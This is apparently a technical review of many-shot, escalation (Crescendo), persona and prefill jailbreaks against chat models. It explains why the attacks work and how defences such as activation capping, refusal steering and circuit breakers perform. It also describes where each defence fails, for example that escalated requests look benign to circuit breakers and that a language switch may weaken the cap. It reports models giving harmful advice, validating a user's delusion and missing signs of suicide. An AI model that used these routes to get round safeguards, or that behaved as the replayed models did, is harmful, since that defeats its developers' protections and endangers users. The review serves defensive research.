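# Internal defences against many-shot, multi-turn and persona jailbreaks

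## How long contexts and conversations weaken a model's safeguards

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for harmful content, for instance weapons instructions or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to give a harmful answer anyway. Some jailbreaks use a single clever prompt, while in others the attacker fills the model's context with text that makes a refusal less and less likely before asking for something the model would have refused at the start.

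A model's context is everything it reads before it writes its next word, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any pasted documents and its own earlier replies. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest contexts grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels. Most safety training still uses short examples, with one harmful prompt and one reply, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026). Accumulating attacks exploit the mismatch between these short examples and the long contexts that models can now read.

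### Three routes

A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt filled with example dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the real request. It exploits in-context learning, the ability of large models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without further training. Given enough examples of compliance, the model continues the pattern and complies with the real request too.

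An escalation attack moves from harmless questions to a harmful one over several turns. In Crescendo, the best-known example, each message looks innocent and refers back to the model's previous answers, so no single message resembles the direct request that the model would have refused.

A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds, which enables it to play many characters, and later training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful assistant. A persona jailbreak instructs it to play a less scrupulous character instead. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried 1,100 such prompts on three open models and got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they asked the same kind of question without the character.

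A model can also move away from its default assistant persona during a conversation with no attacker present, which researchers call persona drift. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused a real programming session of more than a thousand turns at several points and asked 23 models small unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. A model that would typically disclaim any preference in a fresh chat might pick Python after the session. On a scale of assistant-like behaviour from 0 to 3, seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after meaningless filler of the same length. Picking a favourite language is harmless, but a safeguard that looks only for hostile users will miss this kind of drift. The drift often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily after that.

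### Measuring the erosion

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully under an attack. A classifier or a second language model usually judges the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies use different requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. A before-and-after comparison within one study is much more informative than a comparison of success rates across two.

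Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine computing question worded like a violent one. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests.

An attack curve plots the strength or success of an attack against the number of examples, turns or tokens in the context. To produce one for turns, Salmani and Lewis had one copy of a model play a persistent user with a fixed harmful aim and another copy play the assistant, while a safety classifier labelled every reply. Across three open models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. Later in the conversations, the simulated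 user's messages generally became milder while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history, including the model's own earlier concessions, was weakening its safeguards, though a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim. The experiment covered only two harmful prompts.

The rate of unsafe replies can also fall after an initial rise. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested commercial models with users who said they intended to treat themselves medically. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. First-turn results were a poor guide to later ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with fewer unsafe replies than GPT-5.4 Mini, but 96.2% of its initially safe conversations later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

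Extra turns sometimes contribute little to a jailbreak, so a long conversation that ends in one doesn't prove that its length was the cause. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 with an automated attacker, in five conversations each. Four of the fifteen conversations ended in a jailbreak, and three of those jailbreaks came in the first round. Only the one against GPT-5.2 came from rewording a request after a refusal. Fifteen conversations are too few to establish jailbreak rates, and the attacking model refused to write three of the attacks on Gemini, which makes Gemini look more resistant than it otherwise would.

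### The power law

For many-shot attacks, the curve has a simple mathematical form. Anil and colleagues found it by measuring the model's resistance rather than only counting successes. Their measure, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. An answer the model is certain to give scores 0, one with a probability of 37% scores about 1, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 6.9, so a higher score means more resistance. Unlike a success rate, the NLL shows changes even when attacks almost never work, such as a rise in the harmful answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

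Averaged over many requests, resistance after *n* examples roughly follows

NLL(n) ≈ C · n⁻ᵅ + K

C sets the height of the curve and, when K is zero, equals the resistance after one example. The exponent α sets how fast resistance falls as examples are added. K is a floor that resistance never drops below, however long the prompt. When K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, where C sets the line's position and α its steepness. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the relationship on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

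Suppose K is zero and a model gives way once its resistance has fallen to 1. (The threshold is for illustration. Real scores add up over every token of an answer, so a full written reply can score in the hundreds.) Three imaginary models then behave as follows:

| Examples in the prompt | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 4, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 16 | **1** | 2 | 2 |
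| 64 | 0.5 | **1** | 1.41 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.5 | **1** |

The model with C = 4 and α = 0.5 gives way at 16 examples, since 4 divided by the square root of 16 is 1. Doubling the height C to 8 moves the breaking point to 64. In general, the breaking point is C raised to the power 1/α, so when α = 0.5, each doubling of C quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs. This delays the attack, but a long context has room for the extra examples. A second jailbreak technique that halved C would also return the breaking point to 16.

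Flattening the curve is more effective. With the original height of 4 and a steepness of 0.25, the model resists the attack until 256 examples, and at a steepness of zero further examples have no effect. A floor K above the threshold would also stop the attack. The distinction between height and steepness is therefore central to the debate about defences. Anil and colleagues found, for example, that ordinary safety training raised the height but did not change the steepness.

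The steepness of the curve is hard to change because it does not seem to be specific to jailbreaks. Anil and colleagues saw the same kind of power law when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as trivia questions and logic puzzles. They also offer a simplified explanation of where it might come from, in which one component of the model reads the end of each example and averages what it finds there. The average stabilises as examples accumulate, and after n examples the gap between the attack's expected success and its limit is proportional to 1/n. If many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning use the same mechanism, a defence that weakens one may weaken the other. Larger models in the same family also had steeper curves, so their greater ability to learn from examples makes them more vulnerable.

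Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, gave harmful answers to requests involving deception about 1% of the time after 8 examples, 18% after 32, 51% after 128 and 73% after 205. For violent and hateful requests, the rate after 205 examples was 39%.

Other measurements fit the law less well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested open models from the Llama and Qwen families with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. When a malicious instruction opened the prompt, success rates peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, then rebounded near the maximum length. Context length mattered more than the number or harmfulness of the examples. On the Llama models, harmless question-and-answer pairs and meaningless placeholder text both worked at least as well as harmful pairs. In-context learning alone does not easily explain this, because placeholder text contains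 no pattern of compliance to learn. The results may differ from those of Anil and colleagues partly because Kim and colleagues counted successes on 50 requests, while Anil and colleagues tracked probabilities. If the finding holds more widely, a filter that looks for harmful examples in the prompt would miss many attacks.

### Activations and the refusal direction

Success rates and likelihoods measure a model's outputs, but several defences work on its internal computation. At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token it processes. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The activations that matter most here are those of the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer as each layer adds its contribution. An activation can be treated as a point in a space, and some traits of the model's behaviour correspond to directions in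 that space. The projection of an activation onto a direction is how far the activation extends along it. Steering means changing activations along a direction while the model runs.

The refusal direction separates requests that a model refuses from those it answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it as the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones.

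In an imaginary model with only two numbers per activation, harmful requests might average (4, 6) and harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Projecting an activation onto this direction means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The average harmful request projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 and the average harmless one to 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. In this example, the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds the halfway point, 4.7.

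Suppose a long attack moves a harmful request's activation to (3, 2). Its projection onto the refusal direction is then only 3.4, and the model answers. Steering with a strength of 2 adds twice the refusal direction, or (1.2, 1.6), which moves the activation to (4.2, 3.6) and raises its projection to 5.4, so the model refuses again. The same steering raises the average harmless request's projection from 2.2 to 4.2, and the model still answers it. At strength 3, that projection would reach 5.2 and the model would refuse the harmless request too, which is over-refusal.

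Once the attack has run long enough for the harmful request's projection to fall to 2.0, pushing every request by the same amount no longer works, because any push strong enough to restore refusal also makes the model refuse the average harmless request. A defence then has to decide when to push, or act before the projection falls that far.

In 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues found that erasing a single refusal direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One steered model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and many of them pointed clearly different ways. Yet steering along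 any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

Attacks that build up over a long context can disturb these internal signals at different points. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to tell harmful from harmless replies by a model's activations, and the classifiers were over 99% accurate on single exchanges. They then took the final, harmful reply from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model could read. As they restored more turns, the model's activations on the same reply looked more benign, and the classifiers marked fewer of its tokens as harmful.

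*J-Anchor* (2026) reports a different failure in prefill attacks, where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's own reply. As the attacker's text gets longer, the model's refusal weakens faster than its recognition of harm. A defence may be able to use the remaining recognition to trigger refusal again. In a Crescendo conversation, that recognition may have faded too.

### Where defences intervene

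Defences against this erosion differ in where they intervene. One approach holds the model to its assistant identity. Lu and colleagues do this by keeping activations within a normal range along the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. A second, used by *J-Anchor*, restores the refusal signal while the model reads and writes. A third leaves the model unchanged and adds text to its context. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), for example, appends one fixed example of a refusal to every prompt. A fourth trains resistance into the model's weights or into an adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies a frozen model and that the operator can scale or remove.

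## Holding the model to its assistant identity

Persona jailbreaks and persona drift both make the model stop behaving like the assistant its developers trained. Lu and colleagues found a measurable quantity inside three open models that falls when this happens. Their defence, activation capping, monitors that quantity and pushes it back up. It does not need to identify the cause of the fall, which might be an attacker, a distressed user or a long conversation about consciousness.

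### Building the axis

The models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. (27B means 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and leviathan. For each role they wrote five system prompts, which are instructions the model reads before the user's first message. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every prompt with every question gave 1,200 responses per role.

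Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether each response took on the role completely, showed traits of the role but still spoke as an AI, or ignored the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the residual-stream activations over every token of the in-character responses, keeping complete and partial role-play separate. They also asked the model the same questions without a role, using either a neutral instruction such as "Respond as yourself" or no instruction, and averaged those activations. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is this default average minus the mean of the role averages from complete role-play.

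In an imaginary model with two numbers per activation, the default Assistant's activations might average (6, 7) and the roles' activations (2, 4). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the axis v = (0.8, 0.6). The default Assistant's average projects to 9 on this axis and the roles' average to 4.

Subtracting one average from another always yields some direction, so the subtraction alone doesn't show that the direction is meaningful. The researchers therefore ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, on the role averages without the default Assistant. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to professional ones, such as an evaluator or a consultant. The roles' positions along it were highly correlated between models, at above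 0.92. The default Assistant fell at the professional end, about 3% of the way in from the edge of the range that the roles covered, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine directions. The main direction also closely resembled the Assistant Axis at the middle layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are at right angles.

Steering along the axis changed how the models described themselves. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. At extreme strengths, the models tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose whatever role they were given.

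The axis seems to exist before chat training. Lu and colleagues also steered the base versions of two models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Steering towards the Assistant made these models complete the phrase "My job is to" more often with work like a therapist's or a consultant's, and less often with a religious calling. Lu and colleagues conclude that chat training moves a model into a region of characters it already knew and ties it there only loosely. That would explain why a conversation can pull it out without any trickery.

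### The cap

The simplest defence would be to steer every token towards the Assistant all the time. The researchers tried this on the persona jailbreaks, and it lowered the rate of harmful answers substantially. Usually the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Qwen, playing a tax-evading business owner and asked how to reduce overhead costs, had recommended offshore shell companies. With steering, it suggested better supplier contracts and outsourcing. But constant steering risks damaging the model's abilities, according to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude and where three of the paper's five researchers work. Activation capping pushes only when a token's projection is too low:

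h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the token's activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, h·v is the projection, and τ is the limit. In this form, the cap is a lower limit, despite its name. If the projection is above τ, then h·v − τ is positive, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

Take the imaginary model again, with τ = 9, and a token whose activation is (3, 6). Its projection is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6, which is 3 short of the floor. The minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 times v means adding 3 times v, or (2.4, 1.8). The new activation is (5.4, 7.8), and its projection is 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 9. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis stays exactly as it was, so whatever information the model stores there survives. Constant steering at strength 3 treats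 this token in the same way but also pushes tokens that needed no help:

| Activation | Projection | After capping at 9 | After constant steering by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| (7, 4) | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| (9, 8) | 12 | 12 | 15 |

The rule works only if v has length one. With the unscaled difference (4, 3) and a floor rescaled to match, it would move the same token too far, to (63, 51), so anyone who rebuilds the method has to rescale the axis to length one first.

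The formula applies the same floor to every token, whatever the length or content of the context, whereas a reminder at the start of a conversation has to compete with everything that follows it. The method also needs no list of harmful topics and no retraining. These properties are the best argument for it, but that argument depends on the assumption that a model has to leave its Assistant character before it gives a harmful answer.

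### Choosing the floor and the layers

To set τ, Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 responses onto the axis, some from the model as its default self and others from the model after it had taken on another identity. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities. It was also close to the average projection of the default Assistant's responses, so in effect the floor requires every token to be at least about as Assistant-like as the Assistant typically is.

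The 25th-percentile cap is easy to misread. Percentiles normally count up from the lowest value, but then about three quarters of a pool full of role-play would be more Assistant-like than the Assistant's own average, which is hard to reconcile with the Assistant's place at the far end of the scale. An appendix to the paper also describes the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th, which makes sense if the percentiles count down from the Assistant end. The Assistant's own average is probably a safer guide for anyone copying the method.

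If the default Assistant's projections are spread evenly around their average, a cap with its floor at that average will nudge about half of them. Most of these nudges would be small, but they would be frequent even in ordinary chats, although Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour alone. This makes the results on the models' abilities more impressive, because the cap was probably active during much of the testing.

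Capping a single layer did little, and the researchers saw useful effects only when they capped several neighbouring layers at once. One likely reason is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers can undo a single cap. The researchers tried bands of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and of 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, centred at different depths, and did not cap Gemma. The best band was layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Both bands come after most of the processing of the prompt but before the model selects its next word.

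### The jailbreak test

The test used the persona jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers from the undefended models 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Each of the 1,100 prompts pairs a system prompt describing an unscrupulous character with one question that invites a harmful reply. The prompts cover 44 categories of harm, from academic cheating to hate speech. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, judged the answers and agreed with a human judge 91.6% of the time on a sample of 200.

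Lu and colleagues report that capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary of the same work puts the cut at roughly 50%. These are relative cuts, so when applied to the undefended rates, a 60% cut leaves harmful answers to between 26% and 35% of the prompts, and a 50% cut leaves 33% to 44%. Without a persona, the same models answered such questions harmfully at most 4.5% of the time. Capping therefore removes much of the persona's effect, but a capped model given a persona still answers harmfully far more often than an uncapped model without one.

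To check that the models had kept their abilities, the researchers gave them four standard tests:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following precise instructions
- MMLU-Pro, a sample of 1,400 questions on general knowledge
- GSM8K, a sample of 1,000 school mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence, which they included because they suspected that capping might weaken "soft skills"

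Overall performance did not fall at the chosen settings, and some settings slightly raised scores on some of the tests.

That is a good result for a defence of this kind, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers compared settings by adding up the changes on the four tests, so a gain in one ability can hide a loss in another. Small changes also mean little, because evaluation scores came out 2% to 3% lower when the researchers moved to a different software library for running the models. Gains or losses of that size could come from the software.

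It matters more that they chose the settings by their scores on the same jailbreak prompts and ability tests that produced the headline results. Four floors and three band widths gave them 12 combinations to choose from at every depth. The best of many settings usually looks a little better on the data used to select it than on new data, so a fresh set of persona prompts would probably show a somewhat smaller cut.

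A comparison in the paper's appendix suggests that the choice of direction matters. Harmful answers fell by less in both models when the researchers capped along the main direction from the principal component analysis, which closely resembles the Assistant Axis, than when they capped along the axis itself. Capping along a direction that only roughly separates professionals from ghosts is evidently not enough to get the full effect.

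### Four replayed conversations

Each jailbreak prompt contains a single question, so the prompts don't test what happens over a long exchange. To find out, Lu and colleagues recorded four conversations in which a person or a frontier model played the user, then replayed the user messages word for word with the cap on.

In one conversation, the user's first message told Qwen to be an information broker who deals in insider trading. Qwen's projection dropped, and it gave unethical advice turn after turn. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the projection climbed back to its usual range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, though it had complied consistently before. With the cap on, the projection never dropped, and Qwen still played the broker but refused the harmful requests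 or steered them towards legal alternatives.

In another case, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and that the two of them were discovering a new theory of mind. Qwen hedged at first but gave way under repeated pressure. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen said the user was "touching the edges of something real". The capped model treated the question of AI consciousness as open, didn't endorse the theory and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

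The other two involved users in distress. Qwen promised one isolated user exclusive companionship and missed a possible allusion to suicide, and Llama endorsed another user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap on, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. The researchers present the capped replies as clearly better than the originals, but not as the ideal response to someone at risk.

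These replays are vivid but limited evidence. There are only four, and the paper describes the final settings as also validated on the case studies, so they are not a wholly independent check. The user's messages are also fixed in advance. The scripted user keeps pushing as if the model had given its original, drifted answer, while a real attacker would read the refusal and try something else. The researchers found that the conversations still flowed reasonably well, which makes the comparison fair as a demonstration, but it doesn't test the defence against an attacker who adapts. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a public demonstration, lets visitors chat with the default and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side, so anyone can test adaptive attacks there.

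### Does the drift accumulate?

If long conversations gradually weaken a model's identity, the projection should depend on the length of the conversation so far. Lu and colleagues have evidence for and against this. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with three models taking turns as the user. The Assistant's projection stayed near its usual range in coding and most writing conversations, but fell in therapy-like and philosophical ones. Averaged over many conversations, this decline looks like gradual erosion.

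They also converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fitted a regression to predict the projection of the model's next reply from each message. The message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position on the axis (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. The researchers infer that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before. If so, little drift accumulates between turns, and the right message can bring the model straight back, as the hobby trader's questions did.

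The low figure for change is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model's position is 9 while it helps with code, and a distressed message drops it to 5. A second, equally distressed message leaves it at 5. The message completely determines the position, but the change is −4 the first time and 0 the second, so a regression on the message alone cannot predict both changes. We would therefore expect a figure like 0.10 if position follows the latest message, but the figure does not rule out a slow additional drift.

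The high figure may include some of the effect of the whole conversation, not just the latest message. Each simulated conversation stayed in one area, so if the latest message is about a panic attack, the earlier ones were probably about feelings too. The researchers acknowledge that user messages depend on their context. Separating the two effects would require sending the identical message after different conversation histories.

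Ding and colleagues ran a similar experiment on behaviour but did not measure the axis. Their models answered identical questions differently depending on the conversation history, even in coding, where the simulations of up to 15 turns had found the models stable. But the drift often came early and did not grow steadily, which fits a quick shift to a new level better than a gradual change. In Salmani and Lewis's safety tests, by contrast, replies kept getting worse while the simulated user's messages became milder, which is hard to explain by the latest message alone.

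Studies of models that play an assigned character find a different kind of decay, called *instruction drift*, in which the model forgets the role it was given. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work that saw this within eight rounds of conversation. The usual explanation is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of what the model reads, so it gets less of the model's attention. One of the cited studies found that models eventually fall back on their default way of responding. This hinders an attacker who opens with a harmful persona, because the model returns to acting as the assistant, but it also hinders an operator who relies on a system prompt to keep the model safe.

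These findings would fit together if conversations pull models towards a few stable states. Lu and colleagues interpret the insider-trading conversation as a sign that the Assistant is one such state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also links persona drift to stable states, and discusses the possibility that a model talking without a human partner converges on whatever character its training reinforced most. If conversations do work this way, their length matters mainly because it gives the user more chances to push the model from one state to another.

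The dispute matters less for the cap itself than for how much a reduction measured on single questions tells us about long conversations. The cap corrects each token as it is processed, so it works the same way whether a low projection came from the last message or from fifty earlier ones. The 1,100 prompts are a reasonable stand-in for long conversations if the latest message dominates, but not if history builds up in parts of the activation that the axis does not capture.

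### Newer models and other languages

All three models are dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network, whereas a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts. None of them reasoned at length before answering. Qwen 3 can, but the researchers switched this off. Lu and colleagues say that none of the three is a frontier model and that the work should be repeated on the kinds of model people commonly use. A cap on a reasoning model would also act on its private reasoning, where a change of character might matter more or less than in the final answer.

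Follow-up work has mostly reused parts of the method without repeating the jailbreak test. *Many Are My Names* (2026) comes closest to replicating the axis. It builds a similar direction from the difference between Assistant and role-play activations, and it finds features (small recurring patterns of activity) that shift the model along this direction when strengthened. However, it treats the direction as one of several possible measuring scales, not as the unique location of the Assistant. Some of the features also seem to separate the Assistant from ordinary storytelling, which suggests that a cap could interfere with fiction.

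*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses the cap for a different purpose, setting a floor along a "coherent English" direction to keep steered models from producing nonsense. The floor lies midway between the tails of two distributions, one from wanted behaviour and one from unwanted behaviour. This is arguably a better method than taking a percentile of a mixed pool, because it doesn't depend on how much role-play the pool contains.

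*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) independently supports the idea behind the cap. In models that researchers had fine-tuned to have an evil character, persona jailbreaks that worked raised the activations along an "evil" direction, while blunt harmful requests that failed left them near normal. This shows that a change of character was visible inside the model when these attacks succeeded. It can't show whether the kind of prompt or the success of the attack moved the activations, because the two groups differed in both.

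*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reported less encouraging results. It used steering to give two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, different personalities, and then attacked them. The most dangerous steered personality in DeepSeek-R1 was the conscientious, agreeable one, which produced unsafe answers 60.0% of the time, compared with 28.8% for a neutral personality and 25.6% for a mixture of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Conscientiousness is among the traits that Lu and colleagues found at the Assistant's end of the scale, and a character eager to be useful may also be eager to help with harmful requests. QwQ-32B showed no such pattern, and its unsafe rate was 9.3% overall, so the effect may be peculiar to DeepSeek-R1. The steering was also strong enough to make even the neutral version of DeepSeek-R1 less safe, and it did not follow the Assistant Axis. Still, the result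 counts against assuming that a more Assistant-like model is always safer.

Lu and colleagues' tests don't settle how well the cap carries over to other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed Assistant Axes in 31 languages. The Chinese axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one, and 0.51 on average with those of the other 29 languages, which had a similarity of 0.79 among themselves. With a similarity of 0.62, a push of 10 along the English axis moves an activation only 6.2 along the Chinese one. A cap calibrated in English might therefore protect a Chinese conversation less well, and an attacker could test this by switching languages. One proposed explanation for the gap is that the Chinese Assistant is defined partly by following rules, while the English one is defined more by being helpful.

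In a proposal on the research-funding site Manifund, the applicants want to test capping on models that behave well until a particular trigger appears in the prompt and then turn harmful. They write that preliminary experiments suggest capping won't work on them. They report no figures, so this is only a hint, but it is plausible because training can teach a model to do harm without any visible change of character.

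### Attacks that leave the character alone

Attacks that don't require the model to adopt a new character are a harder problem for this approach. The dialogues in a many-shot jailbreak show an assistant complying with harmful requests, so they teach the model to comply rather than to play a villain. A Crescendo conversation consists largely of factual and practical questions, and such requests kept the models in the simulations close to the Assistant end. In both cases the model's projection might never fall below the floor, and then the cap would do nothing. Lu and colleagues tested neither attack, so it is unknown whether the cap flattens or raises the attack curve for either.

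Their data suggest that how Assistant-like a model is doesn't fully determine how safe it is. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen's projection had already returned to the normal range when the user asked about the fake passport, but the model still refused only half the time. The harmful answers that survived capping in the main test are stronger evidence, because every token of them was at or above the floor in the capped layers. By the axis's measure, the model was still the Assistant when it wrote them.

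## Restoring the refusal signal during the conversation

Since a model can stay in its Assistant character and still give a harmful answer, another group of defences works on the refusal itself.

Refusing a harmful request takes two steps, and each can fail on its own. The model has to recognise that the request is harmful, and that recognition has to trigger a refusal. Prefill attacks mainly weaken the second step, while escalation attacks seem to weaken the first as well, which makes the damage harder to repair.

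### How an escalating request comes to look harmless

The evidence comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who attacked two versions of Llama 3 8B: the ordinary one and one with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are a form of training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, so that it breaks off or produces gibberish instead of a harmful answer. The training uses a set of harmful exchanges and a set of ordinary ones. On the harmful set, it penalises any resemblance between the original model's activations and the new model's:

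loss = max(0, cos(original activation, new activation))

Suppose the original activation on a harmful reply is (3, 4). If the new model produces (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.96, and training keeps changing the model. If it produces (4, −3), the two activations are at right angles and the loss is zero. A second penalty keeps the activations on the ordinary exchanges where they were.

Zou and colleagues, who developed the method, found that it cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues then ran automated Crescendo attacks of up to ten turns, 20 for each of ten harmful goals. These succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the hardened one. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one weapons request but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another, though with 20 attempts each the rise could be chance.

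To find out why the circuit breakers missed so much, the researchers compared the activations of the final harmful reply with those of the two training sets. When the hardened model could read the whole conversation, the reply's activations fell mostly among those of the ordinary exchanges. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing, the activations moved towards the harmful set. Circuit breakers scramble activations that resemble the harmful set, so they had nothing to act on in the full conversation. The second penalty may also have protected the reply's activations, since it preserves whatever resembles an ordinary exchange.

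In further tests, pasting the entire conversation into one user message made almost no difference, so the effect doesn't depend on the model treating the earlier replies as its own. Hiding those replies made the final one look more harmful in some conversations but changed little in others, where the user's messages probably caused most of the effect. Apparent harm usually dropped most sharply with the first earlier exchange that the researchers restored.

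This close study covers only five conversations with one model family. Its classifiers were trained on single exchanges, so they may have picked up some difference between single exchanges and conversations that has little to do with harm. But the gap between 3.8% and 54.2% doesn't depend on the classifiers, and it is a warning for any defence trained to recognise harm from single prompts. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* reaches a compatible conclusion, tracing many multi-turn failures to how the conversation's state evolves rather than to weaknesses in individual prompts.

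### A push at every token

The simplest repair is to add a fixed amount of the refusal direction to the model's activations. This doesn't depend on the model recognising harm, so a harmless-looking conversation can't prevent it. But it pushes the model to refuse a request for a cake recipe as strongly as a request for a bomb recipe.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran the best test of a constant push against an escalation attack in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 24,576 features and used 32 at a time. They asked the model for instructions for making a firebomb and noted which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two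 tokens. From these they chose the one that raised refusals most consistently when turned up, and held it at a fixed high value, 10 or 12, while the model ran.

They tested the result with Crescendo conversations on five harmful topics, and compared it with a plain system prompt telling the model to consider safety before answering:

| | Crescendo success | Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
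|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Safety system prompt | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

The steering also worked against multi-turn attacks, although the researchers had found the feature with a single blunt request. But the stronger setting cut the maths score by more than half. Over-refusal can't explain the loss, because the model never refused a question on the ability tests. Evidently, either the feature had other functions too, or holding it at an unnatural value disrupted later layers.

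The system prompt did slightly better on average than steering and didn't reduce the model's abilities. However, it raised refusals on a second set of harmless prompts, XSTest, from 21.6% to 55.2%, a larger increase than steering caused. It also failed in the firebomb conversations, where the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time with the system prompt and 45.5% with steering that held the feature at 12. Steering might therefore still be useful where instructions fail, if someone could reduce its side effects.

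### Pushing only when a request looks harmful

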